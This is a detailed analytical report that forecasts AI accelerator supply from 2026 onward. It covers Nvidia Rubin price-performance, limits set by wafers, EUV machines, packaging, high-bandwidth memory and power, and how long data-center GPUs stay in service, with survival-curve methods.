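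AI chips still use far more energy than fundamental physics requires. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one for every 2,500 watts, and each GPU can do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. That is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Each operation therefore uses enough energy to erase about 50 million bits, far more than the arithmetic involves. Two practical problems limit efficiency sooner than physics does. Engineers can hardly lower transistor voltages any further, and moving data around a chip and its memory uses a lot of energy.

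Better cooling can add little computing per watt. Lee and Greenbaum assume that a data center uses 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, so eliminating the overhead would cut the data center's power use by only a sixth. Mytton argues that AI labs already use modern cloud data centers, so they cannot repeat the savings that other companies made by leaving inefficient server rooms.

According to Epoch AI, computation per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so the power used per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. A forecaster can use this as a quick check on power needs. If real accelerator spending rises 60%, the power needed for new chips should also rise by about 60%.

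### A forecast for Rubin

Rubin's published specifications allow a forecast before sales data exist, though the price is an estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per GPU. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* says this is 57% more than for the GPUs in a GB300 rack, which implies about $35,000 per GB300 GPU.

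Dividing Rubin's performance gain by 1.57 gives the gain per dollar. The gain per watt is harder to estimate because the available power figures differ. Nvidia's figure of 2,500 watts per GPU covers the whole site, but only for a large facility built to Nvidia's design. Lee and Greenbaum assume 3,000 watts before cooling, or 3,600 with it. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, or roughly 2,300 watts per GPU with the same cooling overhead.

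| Measure | GB300 | Rubin | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 15 | 35 | 2.3× | 1.5× | 1.5–2.2× |
| 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× | 2.2× | 2.3–3.3× |
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.0–1.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4× | 1.5× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 288 | 288 | 1.0× | 0.6× | 0.6–0.9× |

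A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same chip is more than twice as good a buy as its predecessor for 8-bit arithmetic, but no better for 16-bit. The 8-bit gain is large partly because the GB300 was weak in that format. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance would show the 4-bit gain of 1.5, while a projection in H100-equivalents would show a gain of 2.2. For running large models, the bandwidth gain of 1.5 or the Inference Performance Index is a better guide.

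Rubin's 4-bit performance is 3.5 times the GB200's on a like-for-like basis. Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops, five times the GB200's 10, but the Rubin figure is a "sparse" rating, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the arithmetic, while the GB200 figure is a "dense" rating, which does not. Nvidia also projects that Rubin will cut the cost per token to a tenth of the GB200's, but that projection is for one model under particular conditions, so it is a poor guide to the average gain across the installed base.

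The specifications have also changed. Lockwood lists an early memory bandwidth figure of 13 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware reported 22 at the January 2026 launch, and Nvidia now gives 19.2. A forecaster who used the first figure would have expected bandwidth per dollar to stay almost flat.

Price uncertainty is at least as large. Using Epoch AI's GB300 price of $43,000 raises Rubin's 8-bit gain per dollar from 2.2 to 2.7. Comparing complete racks instead lowers it to 1.8, at Morgan Stanley's estimates of $7.8 million for Rubin and about $4 million for the GB300. But another Tom's Hardware report puts a GB300 rack at $6–6.5 million, which would raise the rack-level gain to about 2.8. The earlier forecast of accelerator spending excludes the rest of the server, so the chip price is the right one to combine with it. Using the rack price would count the server's cost twice.

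The average gain across the market depends on Rubin's share of spending. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, or 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Blackwell had a similar share of accelerator spending in late 2024 and averaged 66% over the next four quarters. If Rubin follows that path, it might account for about 20% of spending on Nvidia chips in 2026 and 70% in 2027. With the GB300's price-performance set at 1 and Rubin's at 2.23, the average would rise 49%, from 1.25 in 2026 to 1.86 in 2027.

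If Nvidia's new pricing makes Rubin 10% more expensive in 2027, the increase in computing per dollar falls to 38%. At Epoch AI's GB300 price, it would be 64%. If custom chips improve at a similar pace, a reasonable forecast is that the average dollar will buy 45% more H100-equivalents in 2027 than in 2026, with a range of 25% to 65%.

Growth will probably be slower in 2028, because by then most buyers will already have switched to Rubin. Much depends on Rubin Ultra, the next version. Tom's Hardware's *Vera Rubin* mentions rumors that Nvidia's new Kyber rack could slip from 2027 to 2028. The price estimated in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* is about $146,000 per GPU if the rack holds 144 GPUs, compared with $108,000 per GPU for a complete Rubin rack. At that price, performance per GPU would have to rise by more than 35% for buyers to get more computing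 per dollar. A forecaster could assume growth of 30% in 2028 and 35% a year afterward. The later rate is slightly below the 8-bit trend of 40% because shorter number formats can no longer add much.

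## Finding the supply limits on chips, memory and power

Multiplying forecast spending by price-performance gives the computing power that companies could afford, which may be more than suppliers can make. Each accelerator needs advanced silicon, packaging, memory and a data center with enough power. The scarcest of these limits output, and spending beyond that limit only raises prices.

### What the 2027 forecast requires

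The first step in comparing the forecast with supply is to convert the $560 billion of accelerator spending expected in 2027 into a number of chips. In the table, 15% of this spending is assumed to go to custom chips priced like Google's TPUv7, and 70% of the rest to Rubin.

| Chip | Spending | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | $333bn | $55,000 | 6.1m | 8.8 | 54m |
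| Blackwell (GB300) | $143bn | $43,000 | 3.3m | 2.5 | 8m |
| Custom chips | $84bn | $12,500 | 6.7m | 2.3 | 15m |
| Total | $560bn | | 16.1m | | 77m |

These chips would need about 4.0 billion gigabytes of memory, at 288 gigabytes per GPU and 192 per custom chip. They would draw about 34 gigawatts, at 2,500 watts per GPU and an assumed 1,500 per custom chip, including cooling. Custom chips account for only 15% of the spending but over 40% of the packages and a third of the memory, because each costs much less than a GPU.

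### Wafers and lithography machines

A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 millimeters across, on which a factory (a "fab") makes dozens of dies at once. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced dies. Rubin and the newest Google and Amazon chips all use TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing revenue by the price per wafer. TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue was $8.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $20,000 per wafer, that implies 400,000 wafers for the quarter, or 1.6 million a year. Output was a third higher than a year earlier, and another rise of a third would bring it to 2.1 million wafers in 2027.

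Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a gigawatt of Rubin hardware takes about 55,000 of these wafers. The GPUs should account for only about 20,000 of them. A wafer holds about 62 dies of 800 square millimeters. If 65% of them work, it yields 40 good dies, enough for 20 two-die GPUs, and a gigawatt has 400,000 GPUs. The other 35,000 wafers presumably go to Nvidia's CPUs, switches and network chips. Patel expects most of those chips to use the same process by the end of 2026.

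By Patel's figure, the 6.1 million Rubins in the table need about 0.8 million wafers. The custom chips need another 0.3 million at 20 chips per wafer. AI chips used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their designers could get more by outbidding phone makers. That option is running out, as SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to hold over 70% of 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. If all AI designers together get 80%, they will have 1.3 to 1.7 million wafers, which is enough for the forecast. However, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3-nanometer capacity was still in short supply in September.

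Adding capacity requires a new fab, which Patel says takes two to three years to build. Longport reports that Patel considers clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, the biggest limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027.

The fabs also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. A 3-nanometer wafer passes through one about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt require 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million per gigawatt. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes 590,000 passes a year, so supplying one gigawatt a year takes about 3.5 machines.

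ASML can make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans 30% more in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts these at 85 and 110 machines. In the March interview, Patel expected output to pass 100 machines only around 2030, which is already too pessimistic. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that even the faster plan falls short of customer demand in 2027 and 2028, and ASML is looking at expanding further.

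The table starts from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026, the middle of Patel's range. It assumes that each new machine comes into use the year after it ships, that ASML also makes 110 in 2029, and that half of all machines make AI chips. The last assumption comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Computing power per gigawatt starts at 2.3 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and rises 30% a year as energy efficiency improves.

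| Year | Machines at start of year | Gigawatts of AI chips a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 340 | 49 | 110m |
| 2028 | 425 | 61 | 180m |
| 2030 | 645 | 92 | 470m |

Lithography capacity is therefore enough for the 34 gigawatts forecast for 2027. But the number of machines grows only about 25% a year, so AI chip production can grow faster than that only by taking capacity from phones and PCs or by getting more wafers out of each machine. Patel thinks there is little capacity left to take from phones and PCs, in which case half is too high.

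ASML's plans can also slip. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes an earlier plan for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, well above what ASML will make in 2026. Weak orders may explain some of that gap. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that customers have already booked nearly all of the 2027 capacity, so weak orders are less of a risk now.

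### Packaging

TSMC joins most AI dies to their memory with a process called CoWoS, which mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This layer also comes on 300-millimeter wafers, so the number of chips depends on how many packages fit:

Packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that work)

Two 800-square-millimeter dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,600 square millimeters. A cautious estimate, allowing for spacing, wafer edges and faulty packages, is about 12 working packages per wafer. At that rate, the forecast's 16.1 million chips would need 1.3 million wafers.

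TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 and should pass 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The target for 2027 is at least 200,000, and some in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts 260,000 in 2028. A steady rise during 2027 from 130,000 a month to between 200,000 and 250,000 would give 2.0 to 2.3 million wafers for the year. If AI accelerators keep their 2025 share of about 85%, they would get 1.7 to 1.9 million of those wafers.

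Packaging expands faster than the other chip inputs because its equipment takes only seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). As a result, forecasts have been too low. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but the latest figure is almost 50% higher.

### High-bandwidth memory

The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI puts their combined output at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of this memory, which costs $2,900, or about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the quarter's output was about 740 million gigabytes, an annual rate of 3.0 billion.

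Sales had risen 49% in a year, but makers with full clean rooms will struggle to repeat that. If output grows 20–40% a year, it will average 4.0 to 5.1 billion gigabytes in 2027. Subtracting 20% for other buyers, stock and faulty packages leaves 3.2 to 4.1 billion. The forecast requires 4.0 billion, near the top of that range.

Memory makers could convert production lines from ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones and PCs, to high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, rising toward four times in the newest generation, according to upcurious in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* Each gigabyte gained for AI therefore means three or four fewer for other buyers. The lasting remedy is new capacity, which memory makers are already buying. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML expects its system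 sales to memory makers to grow over 75% in 2026, compared with over 25% for advanced logic.

US export rules have changed who gets the memory. In December 2024, just before restrictions took hold, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four main US designers then raised their share of world supply from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. The rules can also leave finished chips unused. Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for China, and their memory could have gone into about 340,000 GB300s. Factories near full capacity make about as many chips wherever the chips are sold, so a forecaster should treat the rules as moving or delaying computing power.

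### Power and construction

Data centers worldwide need about 132 gigawatts of power today and could need 290 by 2030, according to Gartner, a research firm quoted in TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* That is an increase of about 40 gigawatts a year. If AI takes three-quarters or more of the increase, it gets 30 to 40 gigawatts a year. This is only a rough estimate of the supply limit, because Gartner was forecasting what data centers will need rather than what utilities can supply.

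Planned sites provide another check on the forecast. The projects in Epoch AI's June 2026 list add up to about 14.5 million H100-equivalents of new capacity between the end of 2026 and the start of 2028. Even if the list covers only 44% of construction, as Epoch AI's database does for existing computing power, the total would be about 33 million, less than half of what the forecast requires. The database probably misses a larger share of future sites than of existing ones, so this gap suggests the forecast may be too high but doesn't rule it out.

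Developers can put up buildings faster than they can get power. Patel says Amazon has finished data centers in as little as eight months, and Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI allows two to three years for building a very large power plant, and large US plants have historically taken two to six. Many developers avoid waiting for the grid by burning gas on site to generate power.

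Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026) concludes that power is now the bottleneck and that GPU shortages are easing. This is true for a developer waiting for a grid connection but fits the world market less well. If electricity were the main limit everywhere, chips would pile up and memory makers would find it hard to raise prices. Instead, Patel reports that Google has had to install GPUs because it cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centers. Late deliveries of outside capacity to Microsoft in the third quarter point toward Bain's view, however, so power is probably nearly as limiting as memory.

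### Taking the minimum

Each input limits total computing power to the forecast's 77 million H100-equivalents multiplied by the supply of that input and divided by the amount the forecast requires. For memory, the low case is 77 million × 3.2 ÷ 4.0 ≈ 62 million H100-equivalents.

| Input | Needed | Available in 2027 | H100-equivalents allowed | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer wafers | 1.2m | 1.3–1.7m | 84–113m | 2–3 years |
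| EUV machines | 117 | 170 | 112m | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Packaging wafers | 1.3m | 1.7–1.9m | 97–112m | 7–9 months for equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4.0bn GB | 3.2–4.1bn GB | 62–79m | 2–3 years |
| Power | 34 GW | 30–40 GW | 69–92m | 2–3 years |

Memory sets the lowest limit, so a reasonable forecast is that companies will buy about 70 million H100-equivalents in 2027, roughly 10% fewer than they could otherwise afford. The gap between the memory and power limits is smaller than the error in either estimate, but outside evidence also suggests that memory is the tighter one. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The limits also depend on chip design. Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the GB300 with the same amount of memory, so a faster switch to Rubin would raise the memory limit.

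The table covers components available during the year, but a chip takes time to reach a data center. Epoch AI estimates that memory enters the packaging line about eight weeks before the finished chip is sold. If installation takes another three months, memory delivered in September comes into use around February.

Advanced wafers will probably be the scarcest input around 2028. More of the market will have moved to the newest processes by then, while fabs started in 2026 will only just be opening. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says in the earnings call transcript *ASML Holding NV* that chipmakers expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

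Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. On the figures above, that depends on how fast spending grows. Capacity would have to grow 40% a year to rise from 34 gigawatts in 2027 to the lithography limit of 92 gigawatts in 2030. Spending would have to grow at about the same rate, because the power drawn per dollar of chips stays roughly flat. If spending grows 23% a year, the central forecast for 2028, money or local power supplies will be the limit in 2030 instead.

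### Whether longer lead times slow growth

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that scaling slows as projects get larger. Investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion at once, so they expand about tenfold and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next step. Each step takes longer than the last because a slower part of the supply chain limits it.

| Computing investment by one AI lab | Main task | Lead time |
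|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4–5 years |

Lead times rise by about a year for each tenfold increase. By the essay's estimate, this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. To reach that size by then, the $15 billion of computing hardware that OpenAI had in 2025 would have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, instead of 2.2.

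Two sites built by Elon Musk's companies fit the rule closely. The first Colossus data center, with about 100,000 H100s, took 122 days to build. Colossus 2 was started in February 2025 and is planned to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. That is about a year longer for eleven times as much computing power. But its first 280,000 H100-equivalents were running within eight months, so investors could see results before the whole site was finished.

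Other evidence is less favorable to the essay's prediction of delays. The essay gave Meta's Hyperion site a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later list has it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site has also kept doubling every seven months. But about a year of continued growth is a weak test, because the essay predicts only a small delay at first.

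The argument's weakest assumption is that investors wait for one tenfold step to finish before starting the next. If they do, a two-year lead time allows growth of 3.2 times a year and a four-year lead time only 1.8. If projects overlap, a longer lead time delays each project but doesn't slow the growth of the total. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments and the orders ASML is taking for 2028 suggest that companies now overlap their projects. The rule is most useful for fabs, which have always taken more than a year to build. Forecasters can use lead times to estimate when new supply could arrive, without also cutting the growth rate.

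### How shortages raise prices

When supply cannot grow, extra spending raises the price of existing supply. If memory limits 2027 purchases to 62 million H100-equivalents and companies still spend $560 billion, the average price will be about $9,000 per H100-equivalent instead of $7,200. Spending another $50 billion would raise the price again and add almost no computing power.

In the 2026 memory market, DRAM contract prices have risen 40–70%, according to upcurious, while 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on Patel's interview, mentions increases of four to five times. The notes also put memory at 30% of large technology companies' capex. If memory now costs p times as much as before, a dollar of capex buys what 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ p dollars used to buy. The last column applies this formula to the 76% rise in capex that the four largest spenders plan for 2026.

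| Memory price | Extra capex to buy the same hardware | Growth in hardware bought when capex rises 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Up 40% | 9% | 61% |
| Up 70% | 14% | 54% |
| Four times as high | 29% | 36% |

Microsoft's figure is close to the middle row. Its April plan included $25 billion for higher component prices, which means it was paying 15% more for the same equipment.

In 2026 capex rose fast enough for companies to buy more hardware anyway, but in a year of slower growth they could buy less. If memory starts at 30% of capex and doubles in price while capex rises 10%, companies can buy 15% less hardware (1.10 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.85).

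For accelerators alone, the effect of higher memory prices depends on how designers set their own prices. A 50% rise in memory prices adds $1,450 to the cost of a B200. The chip's $37,000 price rises 4% if Nvidia passes on only that amount, or 23% if it keeps the same percentage margin. Custom chips have thinner margins, so passing on the cost alone raises their prices by a larger percentage. Memory was 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that share, the same 50% rise would add about $1,600, or 13%, to the price of a TPUv7.

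Packaging prices matter much less. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rise that would add only about $220 to the cost of a B200. Wafer shortages may not show up in prices at all, because TSMC has mostly rationed capacity among its customers. Patel says that when Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% extra for 2026. Memory prices are a good early warning of a memory shortage, but a forecaster has to watch allocations and delivery times to detect a wafer shortage.

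## Estimating how long accelerators stay in service

Retirements (Rₜ) depend on how long accelerators last. Public figures for this run from one year to nine, largely because they count different events.

| Event | What happens | Effect on the installed base |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A job stops and restarts | None |
| Repair | A chip is out of use for minutes or weeks, then returns | Small and temporary |
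| Permanent failure | The owner scraps a broken chip | Adds to Rₜ |
| Planned retirement | The owner removes a working chip | Adds to Rₜ |

### Why interruptions are a poor measure of failure

The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 stoppages equal 1.3 per 100 GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per 100 over a year. People often quote this as a 9% yearly failure rate.

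Meta was counting stoppages of a single job, though, not dead chips. All the GPUs in such a job work in step, so a fault in one can stop the other 16,383, and the same GPU can cause several stoppages. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Zeoli adds that most GPU memory errors need only a restart and a "row remap", in which the GPU swaps a faulty row of memory for a spare one.

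Error counts in other operators' logs can far exceed the number of broken chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. If each failure had destroyed a GPU, ByteDance would have had to replace the whole cluster about every three weeks.

Meta's count still gives a rough ceiling on the replacement rate. A GPU that fails permanently during training nearly always stops the job, so permanent failures can't greatly outnumber GPU-related stoppages. Meta attributes 58.7% of the 419 stoppages to GPU problems, or about 246, which is equivalent to 10 per 100 GPUs a year. The replacement rate for these new, heavily used H100s was therefore probably below 10% a year, and perhaps far below.

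### What replacement records show

The best public replacement data for recent chips come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports how many GPUs Delta's operators physically replaced. In the table, one GPU-year is one GPU running for one year.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
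| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| GPU-years | 1,098 | 243 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% range | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3% |

The four A100s would no longer start up, and the two H100s had memory faults that the spare rows could not fix. Operators replaced one A100 for every 3,700 critical errors. Repairs reduced computing power only slightly, since each GPU server was unavailable for an average of only nine or ten minutes a day.

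The ranges in the last row are wide because they are based on only six replacements. If failures are independent and happen at a steady rate, four replacements are plausible when the expected number is between 1.1 and 10.2. Below 1.1, the chance of four or more is under 2.5%, and above 10.2, the chance of four or fewer is under 2.5%. Dividing these limits by 1,098 GPU-years gives 0.1% to 0.9% a year. For two replacements over 243 GPU-years, the limits are 0.24 and 7.2, which give 0.1% to 3% a year.

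The data do not show that H100s fail more often than A100s. The H100's estimated failure rate is more than twice the A100's, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. Narrowing the A100 range to about 20% either side of the estimate would require observing roughly 100 failures, which would take about 26,000 GPU-years at a rate of 0.36% a year.

The Delta data may also make the chips look more reliable than they are. Delta's A100s averaged only about 51% utilization, and the count excludes an earlier testing phase, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced hardware. None of the GPUs had run for much more than three years, so the study can't show whether older ones wear out.

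Two larger machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran for longer. According to Zeoli, the laboratory ran 27,756 Nvidia V100s in its Summit supercomputer at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them (about 110) ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault too large for the chip to correct. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out every other kind of failure, and a GPU with one such error may have returned to service. By contrast, *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) mentions 250,000 GPU failure logs from Summit in 2020 alone, or about nine per GPU.

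The GPUs in Titan, Summit's predecessor, were unreliable, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had to rework them three times. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers over 100,000 GPU-years of data from Titan, which had 18,688 GPUs and ran for nearly seven years. The laboratory's summary of the study traces the failures that began in 2016 to a corroding resistor on the GPU circuit boards.

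In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) counted 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016, or 22%. Of these failures, 3,093 were double-bit errors, and the other 1,127 occurred when a GPU lost contact with its host processor. The GPUs ran for 100,000 GPU-years in total, so the failure rate was about 4% a year, more than ten times the rate for Delta's A100s.

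Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, so the laboratory must have installed over 10,000 replacement GPUs from 2016 onward, more than twice the number of recorded failures. It evidently removed many older GPUs before they failed. Treating every replacement as a failure would therefore overstate the failure rate, and a forecast based only on failures would understate Rₜ.

### Counting the chips that are still running

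Most accelerators are too new for anyone to know how long they will last. Leaving them out of the calculation makes service life look too short, especially in a fast-growing fleet.

Suppose half the chips a company buys each year retire at age three and the other half at age six, so the true average service life is 4.5 years. The company buys 100 chips in January 2020 and doubles its purchases every year. The table shows its fleet in January 2026, before that year's purchase.

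| Purchase date | Chips | Retirements at age 3 | Retirements at age 6 | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| January 2021 | 200 | 100 | – | 100 |
| January 2022 | 400 | 200 | – | 200 |
| January 2023 | 800 | 400 | – | 400 |
| January 2024 | 1,600 | – | – | 1,600 |
| January 2025 | 3,200 | – | – | 3,200 |
| Total | 6,300 | 750 | 50 | 5,500 |

The 800 retired chips had an average retirement age of 3.2 years, well below 4.5. Only the small 2020 cohort is old enough to include chips retired at six years, while four cohorts, each larger than the last, include chips retired at three.

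A survival curve avoids this error. It gives the share of chips still in service at each age, S(t). The standard way to calculate it, the Kaplan–Meier method, compares the chips that retire at each age only with those that owners have observed up to that age:

S(t) = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …

Here n is the number of chips that reached a given age in service, and d is the number that retired at that age. The formula has one bracket for each age up to t. In the example, 1,500 chips reached age three and 750 of them retired, so S falls to 50%. All 50 chips that reached age six retired, so S falls to zero. The average service life is the area under the curve, which is three years at 100% plus three years at 50%, or 4.5 years.

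Statisticians call the 5,500 running chips "censored", meaning that their final ages are unknown but exceed their current ages. Each one counts in n only up to its current age. The 4,800 chips from 2024 and 2025 have not reached age three, so the method correctly excludes them when estimating retirements at that age.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, probably makes the averaging error with Titan's data. It uses 2.8 years as the average time before a Titan GPU failed and converts this to a loss of about 30% of computing hardware a year. At that rate, only about 17% of GPUs would last six years. Yet 78% of Titan's older GPUs had no recorded failure, although some left service early. Dividing all GPU-years by all failures gives about one failure per 24 GPU-years.

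### Fitting a curve for wear

A survival curve stops at the age of the oldest chips. To project further, forecasters can fit a Weibull distribution, a formula that engineers often use for equipment lifetimes:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ η)ᵏ)

The scale η is the age by which 63% of chips have failed. The shape k determines how the failure rate changes with age. If k is below 1, the rate falls because most weak chips fail early. If k equals 1, the rate is constant, and if k is above 1, the rate rises as chips wear out. Software finds the values of k and η that make the data most likely. In this calculation, a failed chip contributes the probability of failing at the age it did, and a running chip contributes the probability of surviving to at least its current age.

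Two points on a survival curve are enough for a rough fit by hand. Suppose 95% of chips survive three years and 80% survive six. Then

k = ln(ln 0.80 ÷ ln 0.95) ÷ ln(6 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.1

and η is about 12 years. This curve predicts that 59% of the chips will survive nine years. A constant failure rate that also gave 80% at six years would predict 72%. The gap comes entirely from the assumed shape, which is why the Delta data, with young chips and four failures, can't support a forecast of wear.

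Double-bit errors on Titan peaked twice, at around three and a half years and again later. A single Weibull curve would fit this pattern poorly, so Min and colleagues combined two distributions. They also excluded the GPUs installed from 2016, because those failed for different reasons and pooling the batches would have been misleading. Forecasters should likewise fit each chip generation separately, and each batch separately if a defect affects only some batches.

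Failures and planned retirements also need separate survival curves, because failures depend on the hardware and retirements depend on the owner's plans. In the failure curve, when an owner removes a working chip, the chip is censored at that age. If the two causes are independent, multiplying the curves gives the share still in service. The causes may not have been independent on Titan, where the laboratory had reason to remove the GPUs most likely to fail. If it did, the failure curve would overstate the hardware's durability.

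### When owners have retired older chips

Cloud companies don't publish the age at which they retire chips, but they announce when customers can no longer rent a type of chip. Zeoli collects several of these dates for the K80, P100 and V100, which are Nvidia data center GPUs from before the A100.

| Chip | Event | Date | Years since launch, by Zeoli's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | Google Cloud and Azure withdrew it | – | About 7 |
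| V100 | Azure withdrew it | September 2025 | 8 |
| V100 | Nvidia ended support in new versions of CUDA | August 2025 | 8 |
| P100 | Google Cloud withdrew it | September 2026 | 9 |

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. When new versions stop supporting an old chip, owners can keep using an older version, but the chip gradually loses access to new software. The end of support therefore encourages owners to retire the chip but doesn't force them to.

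A withdrawal date doesn't show when owners retired most of the chips. Owners buy a model for several years after its launch, so a V100 from 2019 would have been only six years old when Azure withdrew the product. Many units may also have been retired before then. If a company retired 9,000 of its 10,000 chips at age five and the last 1,000 at age nine, the product would last nine years but the average chip only 5.4. A company can also stop renting out a chip and keep using it internally, which causes a smaller error in the other direction.

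Google's TPUs are evidence of demand for even older chips. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, reports that Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at 100% utilization. Some TPUs clearly last that long and are still worth running. But Vahdat was describing only the chips still in service, and his statement doesn't include what share of the original chips that is.

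Supercomputers provide better data on retirement dates because their operators usually shut the whole machine down at once. Titan ran for nearly seven years. Summit ran from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke, who disputes very short estimates of GPU life, found no evidence that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set of 27,000 GPUs. At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, operators use GPUs intensively for five to six years and then move them to lighter work for several more (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*). The GPUs are in use 85–94% of the time during the intensive years.

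Judging by these public laboratory machines, accelerators can stay in intensive use for about six years. Public laboratories have less reason than cloud companies to replace working chips early, since they don't rent them out for profit. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence of how long chips can last than of how long a hyperscaler will keep them.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

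A much shorter estimate circulates widely. Sayers wrote in August 2026 that data center GPUs may last only one to three years under heavy use, and five at most under lighter use. The estimate comes from a 2024 post on X by an account named Tech Fund, which quoted an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* spread the same quotation. These reports count as one piece of evidence because they all rely on the same anonymous speaker, who gave no failure data. Vahdat's on-the-record statement about the same company's TPUs suggests a longer life, though TPUs are different chips.

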